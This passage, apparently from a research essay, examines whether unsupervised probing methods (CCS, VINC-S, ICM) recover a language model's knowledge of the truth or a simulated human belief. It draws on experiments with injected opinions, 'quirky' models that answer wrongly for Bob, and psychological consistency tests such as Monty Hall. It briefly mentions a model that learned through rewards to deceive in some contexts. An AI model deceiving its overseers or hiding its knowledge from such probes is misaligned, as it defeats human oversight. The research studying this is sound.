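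Random words are an unlikely problem in practice, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated after each review whether Alice thought it was positive or negative. Her opinion was random, so it was right about half the time. CCS, PCA and k-means probes on Chinchilla all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. The earlier split between CCS probes disappeared, and the same problem occurred at every layer tested.

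Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model still represented the answer in a form a simple probe could read. But the label-free methods found Alice's opinion first.

### An opinion that Alice never states

The text around a new question usually doesn't state what a person believes about it. In the experiment closest to this case, Farquhar and colleagues gave the model three worked examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the text was about a company, and then she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Each prompt also included a fourth, new text without her answer. Half of these new texts were about companies, and the rest covered 13 other topics.

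Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer when the topic was companies. They did relatively well on the other topics, so they had not failed at the task in general. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, even for companies. The effect did not clearly appear in the other two models.

| Added to the text | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
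| A random word | Methods found the word on film reviews, but often the correct answer on topics | Similar on reviews and passages; near chance on topics | More resistant, though some CCS probes found the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | One statement was enough | One statement was enough | Needed several statements, and CCS results were more split |
| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half of CCS probes gave her answer | CCS probes mostly detected whether the text was about a company | Mostly correct topics |

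The prompt's wording also makes the Chinchilla result harder to interpret. Each text ended by stating which choice Alice says, so the two halves of a contrast pair were two claims about Alice. If the text is about a company, Alice gives the wrong topic, so the true claim is the one that says she does. A probe that tracked the truth of the completed sentence would therefore have given the same answers as one that tracked her opinion. The experiment shows that CCS can return a character's answer when the user wants the topic, but it doesn't show that CCS tracked belief instead of truth.

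Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that a user might naturally write, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better with an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The differences on the other two models were less systematic. These results show that the choice of prompt can affect what a method finds, and a user without labels could not tell which prompt had worked best. They don't show that the less accurate probes had found popular belief.

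### Whether the probes had found a belief

In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues gave a simpler explanation for the experiment with Alice's stated opinion. The word "positive" or "negative" appears once in her opinion and again at the end of the text, so a feature that detects whether the two words match would give the same answers as one that represents what Alice thinks. For example, if Alice thinks the review is positive, the words match in the version ending in "positive" and differ in the version ending in "negative".

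This explanation is plausible because noticing repeated words helps a model predict text. Even if it is correct, CCS still failed to find the truth. But it weakens the experiment as evidence about human simulators, because a human simulator has to work out what a person would believe, not just match words. The experiment with Alice's implied opinion avoids this problem because the prompt never gives her answer to the new question, but its results were much less consistent.

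Most of CCS's success seems to come from building contrast pairs rather than from its consistency loss. CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. In the original results from Burns and colleagues, a PCA-based method averaged 70.1%, about one percentage point below CCS. Contrast pairs make truth stand out when little else differs between the two halves, but an added opinion can stand out more than truth does.

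### How a simple probe could learn the random words

The random-word experiment puzzled the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks because both halves of each pair ended with the same word. A probe that detected only the word would give both halves the same probability, which the consistency loss penalises heavily. A probe has to combine the word with the label to reach zero loss.

| Label | Added word | Probe that reads only the word | Probe with zero loss |
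|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Banana | 0 | 1 |
| Positive | Shed | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | Shed | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the XOR of the label and the word. A probe that adds up one contribution from the label and one from the word can't compute it. Whatever the weights, the totals must satisfy

total(positive, Banana) + total(negative, Shed) = total(negative, Banana) + total(positive, Shed)

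The probe works only if both totals on the left are low and both on the right are high, so the two sides cannot be equal. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that the model must already compute the XOR and store it separately, where a simple probe can read it. Normalisation does not remove the XOR, because its average is the same for the "positive" and "negative" texts.

Marks thought this was very unlikely, but the experiments he ran to disprove it, described in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, led him to conclude that Shah was right. He took statements about the locations of cities, some of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A model had no obvious reason to compute the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not". Yet simple probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read it, and every other XOR he tried, with perfect or nearly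 perfect accuracy. When he shuffled the model's weights, the probes could no longer read the XOR of the name and "not", so the model's large number of activations could not alone explain the result.

One commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* could not reproduce the result with a different model. Their probes were over 90% accurate on the two separate features but at most 75% accurate on their XOR. A probe can reach 75% without any stored XOR by computing "or", which matches XOR in three of the four combinations. Another commenter suggested that XORs are a by-product of interference between features. If the presence of one feature slightly changes how a model represents another, a probe could read their XOR from that change alone.

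The dispute matters for the hope that only a few features behave like truth. A completed text in a contrast pair is true if the label at its end matches the correct answer, so truth is also a combination of the label and a property of the question. If models routinely combine the label with other properties, CCS could pick out any of many more features. However, a reply in the same discussion argued that features a model uses often should stand out more than ones it computes incidentally. This helps if truth stands out, but a model that predicts human text may use human belief just as often.

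### A failed test with real beliefs

The Google team tried a more direct test, using mistakes that real people make. They built a set of statements that people with a particular political stance tend to get wrong, and looked for CCS probes that reproduced those mistakes. They found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They could not tell whether their hypothesis was wrong, Chinchilla was too weak, their code had a bug, or the probes had learned something that did not carry over to the test statements.

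Most of the team still thought there was a 90–95% chance that CCS could discover other people's beliefs, and one member put it at 75%. Those estimates must rest largely on the theoretical argument and the experiments with Alice, because this test did not support them. The team was also more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for aligning AI systems, and about 70% confident that the same was true of label-free consistency methods in general.

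*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed fixing this by grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately. If the groups are the "Banana" texts and the "Shed" texts, this removes the XOR of the label and the word, because within each group the XOR depends only on the label. It keeps truth in place as long as each group contains questions with both answers. But the fix works only if the unwanted feature separates the texts into groups, and a person's beliefs about many unrelated subjects may not.

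Canavan and colleagues later found that newer methods were vulnerable too. When they added a character's agreement to randomly chosen solutions to maths problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

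## Do stronger consistency requirements help?

CCS requires only that a probe give opposite, confident answers to a statement and its negation. Researchers have since tried stricter requirements, such as equal scores for paraphrases or labels that a model can predict from one another. These filter out more bad answers, but a good prediction of human belief can meet them too. In experiments so far, requiring equal scores for paraphrases has helped little, and requiring mutually predictable labels has favoured whichever concept was most salient in the model. Most of these experiments used artificial mistakes or conspicuous features of the text, so we can learn less from them about real human beliefs.

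### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A good test needs a model that has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made such models by fine-tuning (further training) eight language models of up to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The training taught each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a rule that often gives a wrong answer when it contained the name Bob.

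| Question | When Bob's rule gives "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's most populous city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Its longitude is above zero |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

They also ranked the questions by difficulty. For example, sums counted as harder if the smaller number was larger, and questions about cities counted as harder if fewer people lived there. In their main test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. An overseer might similarly be able to check simple answers while the model is truthful, but need the truth about hard questions when it is not.

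Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe. On hard questions, a probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between the first two probes. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%.

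That method used labels, but CCS and a PCA-based method train without them, so they can also use questions that nobody can check. Each recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's, CCS recovered only 15% and the PCA-based method 36%.

Labels seem to make the difference here. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that learned through rewards to deceive in some contexts. A truth probe fitted in the wrong contexts failed, but one fitted on a mixture of contexts scored 1.000 at the model's final layer. That probe had correct labels for the deceptive cases, which CCS lacks.

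On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to track either. When the prompt mentioned Bob, probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the output. This is encouraging, but human belief may be harder to avoid. A quirky model need not compute Bob's answer when answering for Alice, so that answer may be absent from the activations a probe is trained on, whereas a model of human text could represent popular opinion on every question. The drop after adding Bob's questions fits this explanation, though Mallen and colleagues did not test it.

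Bob's mistakes are only indirectly relevant to human belief. People do mistake a region's largest city for its capital, but they don't systematically add one to the first digit of a sum. The models also learned Bob's rules in a later round of fine-tuning, whereas they would learn a common misconception from the same kind of text as the facts.

### Adding paraphrases to the objective

In spring 2023, researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere developed VINC-S, a method that adds paraphrases to the search for truth. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, the four parts of its objective.

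VINC-S gives each text a score by multiplying its activations by a list of weights, w, and adding up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and their overall length is fixed at one. The team wrote several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. Let a be the average score of a statement's paraphrases and b the average score of its negation's paraphrases. In terms of these scores, VINC-S chooses the w that maximises

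α[Var(a) + Var(b)] − βS − 2γCov(a, b) + σM

where the Greek letters are weights that the researcher sets for the four terms:

- **Variance**, Var(a) + Var(b), measures how much the scores differ from one statement to another. It plays the part of the confidence term in CCS, because a direction that gives every statement the same score earns nothing.
- **Invariance**, S, measures how much the scores vary among paraphrases of the same statement. The minus sign makes this a penalty.
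- **Negative covariance**, −2Cov(a, b), is large when a statement scores high and its negation scores low, or the reverse.
- **Supervision**, M, grows with the squared distance between the average scores of statements labelled true and statements labelled false. It applies only if some trusted labels exist.

A standard matrix calculation finds the best w directly, so the method doesn't depend on a random starting point as CCS does. Setting α equal to γ and dropping the other two terms gives PCA on contrast pairs, because

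Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b) = Var(a − b)

PCA has no explicit consistency requirement, but this identity shows that it rewards opposite answers. That may help explain why PCA and CCS so often agree.

The paraphrase term doesn't separate truth from human belief. Suppose one direction assigns 1 to true statements and −1 to false ones, and another assigns 1 to statements people believe and −1 to those they reject. If half the statements are true and people believe half of them, each direction has Var(a) = Var(b) = 1, S = 0 and Cov(a, b) = −1, so both score 2α + 2γ. Labels don't help if people are right about every labeled statement, because M is then the same for both directions.

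Now suppose human belief shifts the activations twice as far as truth does, so its scores are 2 and −2. Its variances rise to 4 and its covariance falls to −4, for a total of 8α + 8γ, while the penalty S stays at zero. VINC-S then ranks human belief above truth because human belief shifts the activations further.

Paraphrases can filter out features of the wording. Mallen and colleagues showed why this might matter in a test with one model, Mistral 7B. CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template, but none when they chose each question's template at random from a varied set. It recovered 52% when they put the varied wording inside a standard format that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

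EleutherAI tested many settings of VINC-S on the quirky models, again training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. All the effects were small, and the team concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 with the standard format, averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for a method that used only the supervision term and 0.611 for PCA.

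Even this small gain may not come from the paraphrase term. The best settings all included the variance term and left out the negative covariance term, which lowered performance on average across layers. Leaving it out might explain much of the improvement over PCA. The team also averaged every probe's scores across paraphrases at test time, which would already have reduced the effect of wording.

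EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful, but thought paraphrase invariance was worth revisiting with more capable models. Such models might treat paraphrases more consistently, which would help to remove features that depend on wording. But they would probably also predict human beliefs more consistently, so paraphrase invariance would still not distinguish truth from predicted belief.

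A calculation in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how little such methods depend on which statements are true. The method takes pairs of statements, one true and one false, and subtracts the activations of the false one from those of the true one. It then finds the main direction of these differences. If d is the difference for one pair, the calculation uses only the sum of ddᵀ over all pairs, where ddᵀ is the table of every entry of d multiplied by every other. Swapping the two statements turns d into −d, and

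(−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ

so the direction is the same whichever statement comes first. This means the method doesn't need to know which statement is true. But if people believe exactly one statement in each pair, sorting the pairs by belief instead of truth also gives the same direction. The method would find one direction in either case, and the algebra can't determine which of the two properties it tracks. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also points out that someone has to know the correct answer to write each pair, so the method isn't fully label-free.

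### Labels that predict one another

The method that Wen and colleagues used to have a model label its own data, internal coherence maximization (ICM), goes beyond rewording. It gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, ICM gives the model all the other labelled examples and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the example's label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) is the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α, which usually starts at 50, sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

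Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It usually starts by giving eight examples random labels. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. Suppose the model has labelled "5 + 5 = 8" true and now labels "5 + 5 = 10" true. The two answers can't both be right, so ICM compares the consistent ways to label them and keeps the highest-scoring one, which should make 10 true and 8 false.

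ICM always accepts a change that raises the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by δ with probability exp(−δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls slowly during the search. It accepts a drop of 1 about 90% of the time at the first step and about 43% of the time after 2,000 steps. The search can also return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues started it with entirely wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately.

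They then trained Llama 3.1 models on the finished labels or put the labels in the prompt as examples, and measured the models' accuracy on new questions.

| Task | With ICM's labels | With other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
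| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Identify the blog post by a man | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

ICM did much better than CCS on three benchmarks. Wen and colleagues used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored higher on chat and safety than the one trained on human labels, but lower on maths and code.

Wen and colleagues credit these results mainly to mutual predictability. Without the contradiction check, TruthfulQA results were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the method almost always gave every example the same label. They present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency.

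Mutual predictability can break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of truth. Suppose there are 1,000 statements, and the model predicts each true label from the other true labels with an average probability of about 0.90. Suppose it predicts the labels people believe slightly better, with a probability of about 0.95. Using natural logarithms, P(D) is about 1,000 × ln 0.90 = −105 for the true labels and 1,000 × ln 0.95 = −51 for the human ones. Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM scores the human labels higher for any positive α. If the model predicted the true labels better, ICM would score those higher instead.

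Other results also suggest that ICM finds the concept the model already has. Models learned less from correct labels corrupted at random than from ICM's labels, even though both sets were equally accurate. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. ICM also failed when the wanted concept was not salient to the model, as with the preference for poems that mention the sun.

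Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the log probability a model assigns to a whole set of answers, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. ICM uses a variant that conditions each answer on all the others. A highly coherent set of answers has a short description because the model can predict most of it. In this account, the information these methods seem to create was already in the pretrained model.

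If a few correct labels are available, preferring coherent answers provably optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, provided the model's expectations match the process that generates the answers as closely as possible. Accuracy here means agreement with answers from that process. If the process produces what people would say, the result supports choosing a set of answers that matches what people would say, even where people are wrong.

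### The evidence from TruthfulQA and the blog posts

Two of Wen and colleagues' tasks bear more directly on human belief. One is TruthfulQA, where a method that followed popular belief should do badly, so ICM's score of 90.9% looks like good evidence that its labels followed the truth instead.

However, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, early 2026) found that the contradiction check on this dataset leaked information about the correct labels. The check required two answers to the same question to share a label if and only if their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Because all four are wrong, the check forces the model to label them all true or all false. A model that can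 rule out Rome because it is a capital will therefore label the other three correctly, even if it has no information about them.

The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the check. But even without the leak, the result would only distinguish truth from popular misconceptions. The people who wrote the answer key knew the correct answers, so a model that simulated a well-informed person would also pass.

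ICM did better than the human annotators on the blog posts, but their judgments may have been easy to beat. Some of their labels were close to chance, and a model can't easily predict one guess from another. A widely shared misconception follows a pattern, so it should be much easier to predict.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods did almost as well as ICM. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, recovered 83–100% when combined with a contradiction check. Closing the gap on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can find knowledge that people lack.

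They could not fully reproduce ICM's results either, despite confirming their settings with Wen and colleagues. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. A user without correct labels to check against would not know when to stop the search.

Shrivastava and colleagues warned that their simple methods might fail where false human beliefs are consistent and salient. Their datasets included no such cases, and all had fairly balanced labels and clear right answers.

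### Tests where something else stands out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets to find out what happens without those advantages. They tested bootstrapping as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM, which they did not run, along with CCS, PCA and several combinations. They also tested whether a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger would work on harder tasks.

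In the maths experiments, a model had to decide which of two solutions was correct. Some prompts included the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. In other experiments, Canavan and colleagues changed the punctuation or the tense of one solution. They also used two datasets of real text in which two properties competed.

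| Task | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the correct maths solution | A professor's answer | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Find the correct maths solution | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy |
| Find the correct maths solution | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is factually correct (LIAR) | Whether it is left-wing | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes followed politics more closely than correctness |
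| Judge whether a comment is sexually explicit (Civil Comments) | Whether it is toxic | All methods except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely or more closely |

The last two results occurred even though the prompts specified the right property. On political statements, most methods gave answers closer to political leaning whether the prompt was about politics or facts. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods mostly find the most salient feature, and that the prompt often can't override it.

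Only the professor experiment involves a particular person's belief about the question. Even there, the prompt states the professor's answer, so a probe could succeed by matching numbers, much as it could match Alice's stated opinion by its words. The professor's answer is also evidence about the truth, so a small model that was unsure of its arithmetic could reasonably become more confident in that answer without confusing the professor's belief with the truth. The lost accuracy therefore may not all come from a method reporting belief instead of truth.

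The political results show that a method can miss factual correctness in realistic text, but being left-wing is not the same as being widely believed. Toxicity and punctuation are even less related to belief, and those results show only that salient features can interfere with finding correctness.

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ways to make the methods more robust. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes in an ensemble, in the hope that at least some tracked the truth. The probes were either random directions or the leading directions from PCA. In one version, each new probe received a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. Agreement between probes has the same weakness as agreement between paraphrases, because many probes may track the same unwanted feature.

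The other approach was to add labels from the easy task of comparing numbers, either by training a probe on the CCS loss and the comparisons together or by using the comparisons to weight an ensemble of probes. The weighting strongly favoured probes that did well on the comparisons, giving a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. Adding these labels can remove irrelevant features, but people also know which of two numbers is larger, so a probe for human belief could score just as well as one for truth.

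These combinations sometimes helped, but none worked reliably. According to a shorter account of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the PCA ensemble avoided political leaning on LIAR but not the competing feature on Civil Comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a fix, grouping similar contrast pairs before normalising them, but it did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA in the professor experiment.

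### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

A label-free method can also fail when the data contain no obvious feature it could pick up instead of truth. If every solution in a training set is correct, all the texts that end in "True" are true and all that end in "False" are false. Subtracting the average of each group, as CCS does, should then remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse after training only on correct maths solutions. But they did as well as usual or better after training only on incorrect ones, although the same reasoning applies.

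This matters for safety because serious failures should be rare in real data. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. Only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B version. These results concern the makeup of the training data, not human belief.

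Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the value judgments, but the methods were often about equally confident in both. Bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

That looks more like adopting one group's opinions than finding a fact. But these claims have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show that a method chose human belief over truth. It does weaken Burns's suggestion that researchers could identify a model's own belief by its confident answers to questions that people find hard, because a method may be confident even when there is no fact to find.

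### Separate directions for truth and past belief

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to measuring human belief itself. It compares a probe for truth with a probe that separates what people of a certain era believed from what they considered false. The probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a statement's position along one predicted little about its position along the other. The paper cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and that the era's beliefs were plausible falsehoods, unlike the plain statements used to train the truth probe.

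If the interpretation is right, the model represents truth and past belief separately, as the argument about human simulators assumes, and someone with the right labels can tell them apart. But both probes needed labels, so the result doesn't show which direction a label-free method would find. VINC-S, for example, would favour the direction along which the activations varied more.

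## Transformations that keep a statement true but change what people believe

Reporting the truth and reporting what people believe score equally well under an agreement objective only if people's beliefs stay consistent under the same changes as the truth does. This is roughly the case for paraphrase and simple negation. But psychologists and philosophers have found other changes that preserve a statement's truth and still alter whether people accept it. An objective built on these would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary person. However, the designer must know that a change preserves truth, and a reporter can simulate a person who knows this too.

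### Describing an event by its parts

"Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, so they have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to events. Their experiments confirmed that people judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it can happen, an effect called unpacking.

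Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who were given the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half got the same list with three more diagnoses, such as appendicitis, added before "none of the above". Those three diagnoses and the long list's "none of the above" cover exactly what "none of the above" covers in the short list. The doctors gave these possibilities 50% on average with the short list and 69% with the long one. Since their answers had to add up to 100%, this left less for the two diagnoses on both lists, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

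Negation had no such effect. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each about one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these must happen, yet the averages add up to 164%. When medical students in Toronto judged only whether the same patient would survive the stay or die during it, the two groups' averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

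CCS applies only the test that the students passed. Its consistency term for their averages is (0.78 − (1 − 0.21))² = 0.0001. A similar term that penalised the four outcomes for not adding up to one would be (1.64 − 1)² = 0.41. Splitting events into several parts would therefore be a better way to detect a simulator of human judgment than collecting more contrast pairs.

How much better depends on why people make the error. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains both results by random memory errors. Suppose a person estimates probabilities by recalling past cases and has a 10% chance of misremembering each one. An outcome that happens 25% of the time then gets an average estimate of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%, so four such outcomes add up to 120%. With two opposite outcomes the errors cancel, since 80% becomes 74% and 20% becomes 26%, which still add up to 100%. This explanation would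 imply that the person's underlying beliefs are coherent and that memory errors make the answers incoherent. A reporter that simulated the beliefs without the memory errors would then pass the unpacking test.

A direct translator might also fail a coherence test, because the predictor's own beliefs may be incoherent. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4's probabilities for related events broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, under which an event's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the model was wrong about that item. Coherence can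 therefore help to find errors, but penalizing incoherence would penalize an honest reporter of an incoherent predictor along with the human simulator.

The predictor's internal beliefs may be better than its written answers. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) imposed the rules of probability on models' internal representations and obtained coherent estimates, which suggests that models lose information when they put a judgment into words. This is encouraging for the direct translator, but the method required the estimates to be coherent, so we can't tell from their coherence whether they reflect the model's own belief or a human belief adjusted to be coherent.

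### The Monty Hall pair

Unpacking shifts probabilities by degrees. In the Monty Hall problem, many people accept one statement and flatly reject another that is equivalent to it. A contestant picks one of three closed doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to show a goat, then offers the contestant the remaining door. Consider two statements:

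- **A.** The contestant's first pick hides the car in one game out of three.
- **B.** A contestant who always switches wins the car in two games out of three.

Under these rules, switching wins exactly when the first pick was wrong, so each statement implies the other. But most people reject B. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reports that between 79% and 87% of people in different countries stay with their first door, and that most think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car.

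Some people also have trouble with A, so the pair would not expose everyone. In *Equiprobability principle or "no change" principle?*, the psychologist Bruce Burns (2017; not the Burns behind CCS) removed that difficulty by telling students the starting chances that each door hid the car: 30% for door A, 60% for door B and 10% for door C. He asked them to imagine that they had picked door A and the host had then opened B or C. Only four of 266 gave the right chance of winning by switching. About a third gave answers that kept the original ratio between the two closed doors' chances, and another 19% repeated the remaining door's starting chance.

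The original pair involves no negation, so its agreement loss is

L = [f(B) − f(A)]²

| Reporter | Answer to A | Answer to B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, if the predictor is right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulator of an unaided person | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Simulator of a person who has understood the explanation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

True answers satisfy this constraint and the unaided person's answers don't, because the person is right about A and wrong about B. Paraphrase can't separate the two in this way, since it never changes whether the person is right. Any truth-preserving pair penalises a simulated person who is right about one statement and wrong about the other, but not one who is wrong about both.

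Even then, the penalty may be too small to matter. If ten pairs out of 1,000 resemble Monty Hall and the rest are paraphrases, the simulator's average loss is 0.01. Training might still settle on the simulator if human belief is much more prominent in the activations than truth.

Changing the story can also change people's answers. *Josh Miller’s alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem* (2019) replaces the doors with three boxers, one of whom always beats the other two. You guess which one is best, the other two fight, and you may switch to the winner. Saenen and colleagues report that boxing versions lead more people to switch. But people can choose correctly without knowing the probability. Bruce Burns mentions a variation in which 51% of participants saw that switching was better, while most still put the chance of winning at 50%. A designer who asked the reporter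 which option people would choose might see a change that wouldn't appear in its answers about probabilities.

### Two names for one thing

Philosophers produce such pairs more simply, by replacing a name with another name for the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* illustrates this with Lois Lane, who doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" must have the same truth value because they are about the same man. Lois accepts the first and rejects the second, without being irrational. Gottlob Frege, who posed the puzzle in 1892, concluded that whether a belief report is true depends on how the believer thinks of the object, not just on which object it is.

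Some philosophers resist that conclusion, including Saul Kripke, who blamed the puzzle on our practice of reporting beliefs. The agreement loss is the same whoever is right, because it compares only which sentences a person accepts. On this pair, a simulator of Lois has a loss of 1 and the truth has a loss of 0.

The same substitution could reveal the vault owner's mistake. Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy. "The object on the pedestal is worth a fortune" and "The thief's glass copy is worth a fortune" are about the same object, and both are false. The owner accepts the first and rejects the second. But only someone who knew about the theft could tell the designer that both sentences are about the same object, and that person could tell the owner that the diamond was gone.

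### Knowing that a change preserves truth

Every pair in the training set has this problem to some degree. Let D(x) be 1 if the designer believes x and 0 if not. A designer who includes the pair x and t(x) as equivalent believes that both are true or both are false. If the designer's beliefs are coherent, then

D(t(x)) = D(x)

and the agreement loss for D is zero on that pair. This holds for every pair the designer chooses, however strange the transformation. **A designer can build pairs that expose other people's mistakes, but not pairs that expose a coherent simulation of the designer.** The original argument therefore needs less than it first assumed. A person's beliefs don't have to survive every change that preserves truth, only the changes that the person recognises as preserving it.

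If the designer also knows that A is true, the pair adds nothing that labels couldn't provide, because the designer can infer B from the equivalence and label both statements. The pair is more useful when nobody knows whether either statement is true. It then rules out people who haven't noticed the connection, but not someone who has noticed it and got both statements wrong.

Pairs like Monty Hall could still stop a label-free method from finding what the general public believes, if that is the most salient feature in the model. The remaining simulator would predict the beliefs of someone better informed, like the more careful viewer of the vault's footage.

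If a designer is wrong about a pair, the objective will penalise the truth. The Monty Hall problem shows how easy this mistake is to make. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis consider a host who opens one of the other two doors at random. In 300 games with this host, the first pick is right in about 100, switching would win in another 100, and the host reveals the car in the remaining 100. Switching therefore wins only half of the 200 games in which a goat appears. The first pick is still right in one game out of three, but it no longer follows that switching wins two times in three once a goat has appeared.

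A designer could make a subtler mistake with the unequal doors. Switching wins 70% of the time over many games, but in any individual game it has an 80% chance of winning if the host opens door C and a 40% chance if the host opens door B. A designer who takes the shortcut of subtracting door A's starting chance from 100% might pair "Door A started with a 30% chance" with "Switching now has a 70% chance" and treat them as equivalent. The first is true and the second is false, so the direct translator has a loss of 1, while a reporter that simulates someone who trusts the shortcut has a loss of zero.

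Expertise only partly protects people from this kind of mistake. Fallis and Lewis list more than 20 works, including some by mathematicians and philosophers, that reach the right answer to the Monty Hall problem through faulty shortcuts. When a magazine columnist published the correct answer in 1990, most people who wrote to her from university addresses disagreed with it.

### Letting a machine check the equivalence

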